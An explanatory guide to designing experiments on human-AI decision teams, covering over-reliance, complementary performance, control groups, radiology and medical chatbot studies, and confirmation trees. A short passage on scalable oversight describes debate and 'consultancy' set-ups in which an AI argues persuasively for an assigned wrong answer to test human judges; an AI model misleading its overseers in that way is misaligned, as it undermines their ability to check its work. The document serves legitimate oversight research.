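# How to design experiments that measure human-AI team performance in decision-making

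## What is being measured when a person makes the final decision with an AI's help?

In an assisted decision, an AI system gives advice or information about a case and a person makes the final choice. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked a suspicious area, or a moderator judges a hotel review that a classifier has labelled as fake. Researchers in computer science, psychology and medicine have run several hundred experiments to find out whether the person decides better with the AI than without it, and whether the pair decides better than the AI alone. Quite often, the pair does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

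The hardest case for an experimenter is when the AI is more accurate than the person. The person can then improve on the AI's decisions only by catching its errors without overruling many of its correct answers.

### The basic experiment

An experiment of this kind needs participants, an AI, a set of cases and an answer key, which holds the recorded label for each case. A participant sees a case, then the AI's advice, and then decides. The researchers count how many decisions match the key.

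Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, ran a fairly simple version. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each of them 30 cases. In one task, the cases were hotel reviews, which participants marked as truthful or deceptive. The correct answers were based on where the reviews came from, with truthful ones taken from sites such as TripAdvisor and deceptive ones written by crowdworkers. One group worked without AI, another saw the AI's label beside each review, and a third saw the label and, on ten of the 30 reviews, a short statement of how often the AI was right about reviews of that type.

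The design yields three scores on the same kind of cases: human alone, AI alone, and human with AI. Researchers can calculate the AI-alone score without participants by comparing the AI's labels with the answer key. Augmentation means that the human with AI does better than the human alone. Complementary performance, which some authors call synergy, means that the human with AI also does better than the AI alone.

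Both outcomes depend on what the person does with each piece of advice. Over-reliance means following the advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is correct. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

### One hundred cases

In an invented example, a person and an AI separately judge the same 100 cases, and the researchers sort the cases by whether the person, the AI, both, or neither got them right.

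| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 62 | 8 (opportunity) | 70 |
| **Human wrong** | 23 (risk) | 7 | 30 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The AI scores 85 and the human 70. The opportunity is the 8 cases that only the human gets right, where using the human's answer would correct an error by the AI. In the 23 cases that only the AI gets right, the human's answer would replace a correct one, which is the risk. Both are right in the other 62 cases that at least one of them gets right, so someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would score 62 + 23 + 8 = 93. This ceiling is 8 points above the AI's score.

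Now suppose the person sees the AI's advice and still gets the 62 shared cases right and the 7 shared failures wrong. She keeps her own answer on 6 of the 8 opportunity cases and accepts the AI's answer on 13 of the 23 risk cases. Her score is 62 + 6 + 13 = 81. That is 11 points above her unaided score, so there is augmentation, but 4 points below the AI's score. A colleague who catches the AI's error in only 3 of the 8 opportunity cases but accepts its answer in 22 of the 23 risk cases scores 87, which is above both the unaided score and the AI's score. The first person caught more errors but scored lower because she rejected ten of the AI's correct answers.

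The example also shows why the term over-reliance is slightly ambiguous. Following the AI on any of the 15 cases it gets wrong counts as over-reliance, but she would have got only 8 of those cases right alone. For this reason, some formal measures of reliance use the person's own answer, recorded before the advice appears.

The invented accuracies are similar to real ones. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI check the factual accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and individual human ratings were 75.1% accurate on average.

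*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines the opportunity as the probability that the human is right and the AI is wrong, and the risk as the probability that the AI is right and the human is wrong. The ceiling is the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity. The researchers measured all three on 3,957 items from eight datasets, taking the most common answer of three unaided raters as the human answer. The humans scored 62.5% and Sonnet, the AI model, scored 65.3%. The opportunity was 12.7%, the risk 15.5% and the ceiling 78.0%. Human and AI scored about the same partly because the researchers used only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. The opportunity has to be smaller with an AI that is 85 or 90% accurate.

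Having an opportunity does not mean that people will use it. In the same study, some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. On the items that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, human accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it. On the items that Sonnet got right, human accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it, so the overall figures do not show either difference. Shi and colleagues caution that these observational comparisons between conditions do not establish that the assistance caused the differences.

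Older experiments had already found strong over-reliance among professionals. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a purported AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues as evidence that people discount correct advice.

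### What the experiments have found on average

The most cited summary of this literature is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which statistically pools results from many experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept a paper only if it reported a quantitative score for the human alone, the AI alone and the human with AI, with enough statistics to compute an effect size. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These papers reported 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many had several conditions or measures.

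The effect size was Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means a difference of half a standard deviation. Using *g* lets researchers pool accuracy rates with error scores and quality ratings, but they can't read the result as percentage points.

On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is augmentation. They did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no complementary performance on average. The positive figure may be somewhat inflated, because a test for publication bias suggested that experiments showing augmentation were more likely to be published. The same test found no sign of this bias for the negative figure.

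The averages combine opposite results, depending on whether the human or the AI performed better alone. When the human was better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), though still better than the human alone (*g* = 0.74). More than 95% of the systems in the sample left the final decision to a person, so these results apply directly to assisted decisions.

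Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at telling when to trust it. In the 100-case example, a person who followed the AI on a random half of the cases and her own judgement on the rest would expect to score 77.5, halfway between 70 and 85. Random mixing like this can never beat the better partner, so people must have been somewhat selective in the experiments where the human was better than the AI and the combination did better still. But nobody assigned experiments at random to have a stronger human or a stronger AI, so the two groups of experiments may also differ in other ways.

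Their example is the fake-review task, in which the AI alone scored 73%, the human alone 55% and the human with AI 69%. The AI's help raised the participants' score by 14 points, but they still scored 4 points lower than the AI alone. In another task from the same paper, naming birds in photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but the unaided humans scored 81% and the humans with AI 90%.

Some details in the original paper affect how much this example can show. The "AI" was a mock-up whose answers Cabrera and colleagues fixed so that every participant saw 8 errors in 30 cases. Seven of the errors were in a set of ten reviews that were either very short or full of exclamation marks. Participants were told that the AI was 90% accurate. The 69% also appears to come from the group that saw extra statements about the AI's accuracy. That group did significantly better than the unaided group, by an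 interval of 6 to 22 points, and the midpoint of 14 matches the gap between 55% and 69%. The group that saw only the AI's labels did not improve significantly. People who score 55% unaided also have very little knowledge of their own for catching the AI's errors, since guessing between truthful and deceptive would score 50%.

A stronger human does not guarantee a gain either. On a third task, classifying satellite images, unaided participants scored about 90%, far above the AI, which was again 73% accurate, and the three groups did not differ significantly.

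All of this predates current models. Most of the AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were not generative, and the newest experiments appeared in mid-2023. The results may have been changing even within that sample. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, points out that the 2022–23 experiments alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

Better AI has not so far turned the negative figure positive. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, covering 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes as of 26 October 2026. Augmentation was *g* = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Compared with the better of human and AI, the effect was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), or −0.20 once they removed outlying experiments. AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also includes only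 peer-reviewed work, so it misses preprints, where results on the newest models tend to appear first. Even so, its negative result agrees with the earlier one, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies.

In a reply from another group, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) dispute what the average means. They coded how much chance participants had to learn in all 74 papers of the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether decisions were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions the pooled effect relative to the better partner working alone was 0.12, compared with −0.17 elsewhere, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that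 no study varied feedback experimentally, so the difference could come from something else about those ten papers. Their point still holds that an experiment in which participants cannot find out when the AI fails measures how people use an unfamiliar adviser, and they may do better with one they have come to know.

### Why the person keeps the final decision

Even when the AI scores 85 and the person 70, the AI cannot be left to decide alone in many settings. Vaccaro and colleagues mention legal, ethical and safety reasons that rule out full automation. Accountability is a related reason, since a patient or a defendant may be owed a decision-maker who can give reasons and answer for a mistake. Average accuracy can also mislead when some errors do more harm than others. In radiology or bail decisions, a person who prevents a few rare and very harmful errors may be worth having even if she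 lowers the overall score.

People also have information that the AI lacks. A doctor has examined the patient, while the software has only the image. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models this mathematically. A person who combined the AI's evidence with her own by the rules of probability would never do worse than either would alone, and she would do better than both whenever she knew something that the AI's evidence did not include. If she counts shared evidence twice, that guarantee no longer holds, and in this model a more capable AI can then make the pair less accurate.

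The remaining reason is the supervision of AI systems themselves. Developers use human judgements to train models and to check them for harmful behaviour, and the models' outputs are getting longer and harder to assess. Research on how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided is called scalable oversight, though Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer "amplified oversight". A supervisor who approves everything a good AI proposes will score well but catch none of its mistakes.

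None of these reasons shows that the pair is accurate, and a comparison with the unaided person cannot show how much accuracy is lost by involving the person. A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues is the standard example. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written patient cases, half with access to a language model and half without. Their median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% and 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model, GPT-4, scored 92% by itself on the same cases, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. The physicians with access to it therefore had good help available and got almost nothing out of it. That problem needs a different remedy from a model with little to offer, but comparing the two groups of physicians cannot show which problem is present.

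GPT-4 is long out of date, but later clinical evidence is still mixed. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials of clinicians working with language models. In the trials that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always outperform it.

Even where the law requires a human decision, the AI-alone score can be used to measure how many correct decisions are lost because of that requirement. For the person who scored 81 in the 100-case example, the loss is four in every hundred. Most researchers never collect the AI-alone score. Of the 451 experiments behind the augmentation estimate in the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, only 54 could be used to compare the human-AI team with the better of human and AI.

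## What should the assisted person be compared with?

An experimenter can compare people who get an AI's advice with people who have no help, people who have ordinary tools such as web search, people who get a plainer form of the same advice, or the AI working alone. The same assisted score can be a large gain in one comparison and a loss in another.

In the earlier 100-case example, the person scored 70 alone, the AI scored 85, and the person with advice scored 81. Suppose the advice was a label plus a written argument for it, and the researchers tested two more groups of similar people on the same cases. One group had a web browser and no AI, while the other saw the AI's label without the argument.

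| Compared with | Their score | Assisted person's lead | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 70 | +11 | The advice helps people who would otherwise have nothing |
| People with web search | 79 | +2 | The advice adds little to what people can already do |
| People who see only the label | 82 | −1 | The written argument does not help |
| AI alone | 85 | −4 | Involving the person costs four correct decisions |

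A researcher who compared assisted people only with an unaided group would report an 11-point gain and could not know that a web browser provides nine of those points. Without the label-only group, she would probably credit the written argument with a gain that the label produces by itself.

The unaided group is still useful even though few people work without any tools. The opportunity and the risk both depend on the unaided person's answers, so without those answers researchers cannot tell whether the person had anything to add to the AI.

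### People with ordinary tools

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) compared people using a chatbot with a control group using any source they would normally use at home. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 participants in the UK to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or the control group. Each participant read one or two of ten invented medical scenarios, chose a level of care on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind the choice. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

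The chatbots did not help. Participants chose the right level of care about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between any chatbot group and the control group. Fewer than 34.5% of the chatbot users' answers named a relevant condition, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher. If the control group had been barred from looking anything up, it would probably have done worse, and the chatbots might have seemed useful.

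When people in a control group can choose their own tools, the group's score cannot show which method worked better. Bean and colleagues say on their website that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement, but their control group mixed the two. Their claim also holds only for naming conditions, since the groups did equally well at choosing the level of care. People in a control group with a free choice of tools may also decide to use a chatbot, which makes the comparison less clear.

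### Did the AI alone have the same information?

Working without users, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. The first figure is about 60 percentage points higher than their users achieved, but the models had different information in the two tests. The researchers gave each model the full text of the scenario and the questions in the AI-alone test, while the model had only what the user typed in the other test.

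Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, so the gap between the model alone and its users can be split into two parts. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with users. Its users named one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. The rate therefore fell by about 29 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least 31 more between the conversation and the user's answer. Llama 3 and Command R+ named a relevant condition in 67.0% and 73.2% of their conversations.

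Part of the first loss came from incomplete descriptions. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 users had left necessary information out of their first message, though seven of them added symptoms later. A chatbot that asked better questions might recover some of this loss, but it would not help users who see the right condition on the screen and leave it out of their answer.

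Some of the second loss comes from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer lists had an advantage. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, which gave them fewer chances to match, although a slightly larger share (38.7%) were correct.

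Whether 94.9% is the right AI-alone score depends on the decision the study should inform. A clinic that can feed a complete record to a model might reasonably use that score. At home, the AI never works alone, because somebody has to describe the symptoms to it. Researchers could get a fairer score for that setting by asking the model for its own final answer at the end of each real conversation. The 65.7% to 73.2% range is a rough substitute, though it counts a condition mentioned anywhere in the conversation, not just in a final answer.

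Researchers cannot avoid the problem by simulating the users. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. How well they did on a scenario was also unrelated to how well real people did on it.

All three models date from 2024. Newer models would probably score higher on the full scenarios, but Bean and colleagues do not establish whether people using them would also do better.

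### Simply consulting the model

Researchers who add something to an AI's advice, such as an explanation or a checklist, need a comparison group that gets the advice alone. *Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, reports two experiments of this kind. The questions came from medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them. They told participants that the model was right most of the time, but not always.

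In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They answered alone, questioned GPT-3.5 as they liked, and then answered again. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each possible answer. The researchers hoped this would counteract confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

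The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of questions, generated by the same model, that they could look up to check its answer.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
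| First answer, before any help | 55% | slightly above 50% |
| Plain consultation | 69% | 74% |
| Consultation with structured assistance | 73% | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% | 75% |

Neither form of structured assistance significantly affected overall accuracy. In the first experiment, people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. In the second, experts judged only about 40% of the generated questions likely to help a non-expert, so the result is weak evidence of what better guidance could do.

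In the first experiment, initial answers averaged 55%, and people who read both arguments ended at 73%. Most of that gain also appeared in the plain-consultation group, which only chatted with the model. Without that group, it would have been natural to credit the arguments for the gain. Anyone who had simply accepted the model's answers would have scored 75%.

The second experiment also had ten people who did the web research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. The AI seems to have raised accuracy by more than 20 points over the first answers, but it added almost nothing compared with giving people a browser and 20 minutes. This second comparison is inconclusive because the group was so small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Its scores ranged from 50% to nearly 90%, and the 95% confidence interval for the average is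 roughly 64% to 82%.

The plain version can itself be too easy to beat. Some experiments on scalable oversight test debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Several compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. A judge who always trusts this consultant scores 50%. Real systems are right more often than that, so a method can beat this consultant and still be worse than ordinary use of the model. In "open consultancy", the AI argues for whichever answer it would give anyway. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

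Consultation is also hard to compare with the AI alone when the model's answers vary between conversations. In 72 conversations in the first experiment, the participant ended up with the right answer although the model's recorded answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had argued for the correct answer, so the participant had not caught an error. Recchia and colleagues avoided this problem in the second experiment by showing everyone the same written text. They also doubt that outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone always reflects good judgement of the AI's arguments, because people in an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest.

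### Separating the advice from the person's other information

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, designed a radiology experiment that can show whether advice fails because it adds little information or because people use it badly. The results first appeared in a 2023 working paper, and the latest version is from August 2026.

The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists and gave them chest X-rays from 324 past patients. In some readings the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and in others they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and said whether they would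 recommend treatment or follow-up. The answer key came from averaging the opinions of five chest specialists, who had both the X-ray and the history.

The radiologists' decisions agreed with the key 73.2% of the time. The researchers compared the radiologists' probabilities with the AI's using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the finding gets a higher probability than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical model that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided estimate reached 0.88, so combining the two could improve on the AI alone.

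Seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy, although it moved their probabilities towards the AI's and shrank the average distance between the two by 18.3%. Seeing the clinical history did help, reducing their average distance from the answer key by 4.0%. The radiologists could therefore use extra information, and they were not ignoring the AI.

The average effect was flat because gains and losses offset each other. The AI's predictions improved radiologists' performance when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but worsened it when the AI was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the performance of those who were already confident, and usually right, that nothing was there.

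To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people combine two sources of evidence. It uses odds, which are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(reported odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the ratio of how common its prediction is among patients who have the finding to how common it is among patients who do not. A person who followed the rules of probability would set both *b* and *d* to 1, and would calculate this ratio only among patients who already look the same to her, so that she did not count the same information twice.

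Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the odds that the patient has the finding at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI's prediction is 4 times as common among patients with the finding as among those without it. But the prediction rests largely on the same shadow, so among patients whose X-rays look like this one, it is only 1.2 times as common. The correct odds are therefore 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 to 1, or 78%. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she gets 3 × 4 = 12 to 1, or 92%. If she also underweights the AI by giving it half its weight (*b* = 0.5), the 4 becomes its square root, 2, and she reports 6 to 1, or 86%, which is still too confident.

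In the model that fitted the radiologists best, they gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own and treated it as independent of what they had already seen. The damage comes from the second error, which counts shared evidence twice. In the theoretical analysis, a person who only underweights the AI still benefits from it, though less than she could.

Because the experiment tested radiologists alone, radiologists with the AI's prediction, and the AI alone, the researchers could also calculate which of the three should decide each case. For most patients, the best choice was the radiologist alone or the AI alone. A radiologist who saw the AI's prediction was rarely the best choice.

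### One condition per person, or several

Bean and colleagues used a between-subjects design, in which each participant is in only one group. The results are easy to interpret because nothing a participant learns in one condition can affect their performance in another. But the design needs many participants, because differences in skill between people add noise to every comparison. Agarwal and colleagues judged it impractical for radiologists, whose time is expensive, unless the effect was extremely large.

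In a within-subjects design, each person works under several conditions and is compared with herself. Her performance may also change because she remembers cases, gets tired, or improves with practice. Agarwal and colleagues used three versions of this design, each with different weaknesses.

In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' cases, 15 in each of the four conditions, with the conditions in random order. No radiologist saw the same patient twice, so memory of a case could not affect the answers, but no one gave both an assisted and an unaided answer about the same patient.

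In the second, 33 radiologists read each of 60 patients' cases under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. This gap, called a washout, is meant to let people forget the cases. It seems to have worked, since radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

In the third study, 35 radiologists read images from 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it. Because the unaided reading came first, memory of the AI's predictions could not affect it. But a change in the second reading might come from the AI or from seeing the images a second time.

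The researchers found no sign that order affected the quality of diagnoses, although people worked faster as they got used to the software. They also reanalysed the first two versions as between-subjects experiments, using only each radiologist's first condition. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

Other studies guard less well against order effects. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) describe two of them in *Beyond AI advice*, a reanalysis of ten datasets. In a 2022 colonoscopy study by Reverberi and colleagues, 21 doctors diagnosed 504 lesions on video without advice, then diagnosed the same lesions with an AI's advice at least two weeks later. Everyone did the unaided session first, so practice could account for some of any improvement. In a 2024 skin cancer study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors diagnosed the same images alone, then with an AI's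 diagnosis, then with an explanation as well. The explanation always came with the third look, so its effect cannot be separated from the effect of looking again. Randomising the order, as Agarwal and colleagues did in their first version, removes this problem.

### Asking for an answer before the advice

If participants answer before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards, the experimenter can see who switched from a correct answer to follow wrong advice and who used correct advice to fix a wrong answer.

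If people answer only after seeing the advice, researchers have to infer these changes from group averages. Berger and colleagues did this for four of their ten datasets, in which separate groups worked with and without advice. Suppose 40% of the unaided group disagree with the AI on a case, but only 30% of the advised group do. The advice has apparently reduced disagreement by 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 25%. This estimate is crude because it misses changes in opposite directions that cancel out, and it doesn't show which people changed their minds.

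Asking first also has a drawback, because it can change how people use the advice. A person who has committed to an answer may defend it and reject good advice that she would have accepted if she had seen it at once, or the extra thought may help her notice an error. The experiment would then measure reliance in a procedure that differs from ordinary use, where the software often shows its suggestion immediately.

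Researchers can test whether asking people for their own answer first affects their final answer by randomising the order. Fogliato and colleagues did this in a 2021 study of rearrest predictions, showing some participants the algorithm's prediction at the start and others only after they had made their own. If the two groups' final answers are about equally accurate, asking first has probably not distorted much, and the researchers can use the recorded changes of mind. If accuracy differs, the reliance figures apply only to people who answer first.

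A first answer is also a poor measure of what people can do alone if they know that help is coming. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, first answers were barely better than chance, but people who had only web search were right 73% of the time. The first answers were still useful for tracking how people's judgments changed. The researchers asked again after participants had read the AI's answer, and once more after the web research, and found that the research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong.

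### Keeping the human and the AI apart

All of these designs assume that the person should see the AI's advice, but in the hybrid confirmation tree nobody sees it. A person and an AI judge each case independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The result is the same as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but the second person judges only the disputed cases.

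Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary advice using ten existing datasets, which contain over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and fake reviews. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with those of every possible pair of people who had judged the case unaided, then calculated how often the procedure would have been right.

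The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (4.45 when pooled). Four of the datasets also had groups who received explanations with the advice, in 16 versions. The tree was more accurate than people in 11 of these versions, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. Those three were all from the fake-review task, where unaided people scored 51.1% and so made very poor tiebreakers.

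The advantage came from how each procedure settled disagreements. When the AI was right, people who had disagreed with it switched to its answer 34% of the time, while the tree's independent tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, and the tiebreaker chose the correct answer 47% of the time. The person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in about 21 of these and wrong in about 13. Advised people would get roughly 17 or 18 of the 34 right, and the tree would get 21.

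But following the AI in every dispute would also get 21 right. On these averages, the tree does about as well as the AI alone, so beating assisted people does not by itself amount to complementary performance. The researchers' formula for the tree gives a more general answer. If *h* is the accuracy of each person, *a* is the accuracy of the AI, and all errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

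*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong and both people are right. The third covers cases where the first person is wrong but the AI and the tiebreaker are right. With *h* = 0.70 and *a* = 0.85, as in the 100-case example, the tree scores 84.7%, just below the AI's 85%. People would need an accuracy slightly above 70% for the tree to beat that AI, and about 81% for it to beat an AI that is right 95% of the time. If people tend to make the same mistakes as each other, they would need to be even more accurate.

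The tree also uses more labour, since it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the advice condition used one person per case. A comparison with equal staffing would also let the advised person consult a colleague on some cases. Unlike anyone in the reanalysed data, a tiebreaker in a real clinic might know that the first two judgements conflicted, which could change how she decides.

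Still, researchers can calculate the tree's score without collecting more data whenever they have the AI's answers and at least two unaided people's answers for each case. The score is a useful comparison for any study of advice because it shows whether the same people and the same AI would have done better without any contact. The tree is less suitable when the person's main job is to catch the AI's errors, because on the cases the AI got wrong, it was 11.9 points less accurate than people who had seen the advice.

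## How large can the AI's lead in accuracy be?

A person can sometimes improve on a far more accurate AI. But as the AI's lead grows, she has fewer of its errors to correct and more of its correct answers to spoil. An experimenter can accept the lead that exists in practice, or shrink it by choosing the cases or changing the AI. This choice matters because the same person, behaving the same way, can do better than the AI on one set of cases and worse on another.

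### The most a person can add

Let *O* be the opportunity, *R* the risk, and *B* the share of cases that both the human and the AI get right. The human's accuracy is *B* + *O* and the AI's is *B* + *R*. The ceiling is then:

ceiling = *B* + *R* + *O* = AI accuracy + *O* = human accuracy + *R*

The largest possible gain over the better party is therefore the smaller of *O* and *R*. In the 100-case example, that is 8 points.

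Every opportunity case is an AI error, so the opportunity can never exceed the AI's error rate. It is usually smaller, because people also fail on some of those cases. If the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the opportunity is the human's accuracy multiplied by the AI's error rate. For a person who is right 70% of the time, this gives:

| AI accuracy | AI's lead | Opportunity | Risk | Risk ÷ opportunity |
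|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 1.0 |
| 85% | 15 | 10.5 | 25.5 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 25 | 3.5 | 28.5 | 8.1 |
| 98% | 28 | 1.4 | 29.4 | 21.0 |

The 100-case example has an opportunity of 8 instead of 10.5 because the two parties' errors coincide slightly more often than chance would predict.

### What the person needs to break even

Suppose that a person keeps the answer whenever she and the AI agree, and that neither can rescue a case they both get wrong. She corrects a share *c* of the opportunity cases and overrules the AI on a share *v* of the risk cases. Her score is then:

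AI accuracy + *c* × *O* − *v* × *R*

A person working with the AI beats it only if *c* × *O* is greater than *v* × *R*, where *c* is the share of the *O* opportunity cases she corrects and *v* is the share of the *R* risk cases in which she doesn't follow the AI. In this example, the AI scores 85, and there are 8 opportunity cases and 23 risk cases. If she corrects half of the opportunity cases and follows the AI on 90% of the risk cases, she gains 4 and loses 2.3, for a score of 86.7. If she corrects 30% and follows the AI on 80%, she gains 2.4 and loses 4.6, for a score of 82.8.

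In other words, *c* ÷ *v* has to exceed *R* ÷ *O*. In the example, *R* ÷ *O* is 23 ÷ 8, or about 2.9, so she has to correct the AI's errors at nearly three times the rate at which she overrules its correct answers. Even if she corrected every error she could, she would have to overrule fewer than 35% of the correct answers in the risk cases.

The risk equals the opportunity plus the AI's lead, so the ratio is also 1 + (lead ÷ opportunity). A 15-point lead requires a ratio of 2 when the opportunity is 15 points and a ratio of 6 when it is 3 points, so no single lead can serve as a cut-off.

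### Four ways to set the lead

| Choice | What the study can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the natural lead | Whether people improve on this AI in the work it would really do | There are few AI errors, so the study needs many cases |
| Choose cases on which human and AI accuracy are similar | Whether a form of help makes people better judges of the advice | The scores do not apply to the ordinary mix of cases |
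| Use only cases where the AI is unsure | Whether people add anything on the cases a system would refer to them | The study misses errors that the AI makes confidently |
| Simulate an AI of chosen accuracy | How the size of the lead affects people's decisions | The researcher decides where the errors fall, and so sets the opportunity |

### Choosing cases on which accuracy is similar

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) argue for studying people and AI with similar accuracy. They reviewed studies in which an AI's explanations had improved people's decisions and found that the AI alone had done better than people with its help. In one study of deceptive hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with help, while the AI scored 87.0%. Bansal and colleagues wanted to test explanations in a setting where people and the AI could each correct more of the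 other's errors.

Their experiments used 1,626 crowd workers and three tasks. The tasks were judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for Amazon book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Pilot groups working without help scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. The researchers then picked 50 unambiguous reviews for each review task so that the AI was right on 84% of them. The AI was right on 65% of the 20 LSAT questions.

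About 100 people took part in each condition. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw explanations: highlighted passages in the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT questions. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, some supported its two most likely answers, and some covered the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. On the review tasks, participants earned an extra bonus if their accuracy was above 90%, which they couldn't achieve by simply following the AI.

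Every assisted group achieved complementary performance, but no form of explanation did significantly better than showing the AI's confidence alone. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. On the beer review and LSAT tasks, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

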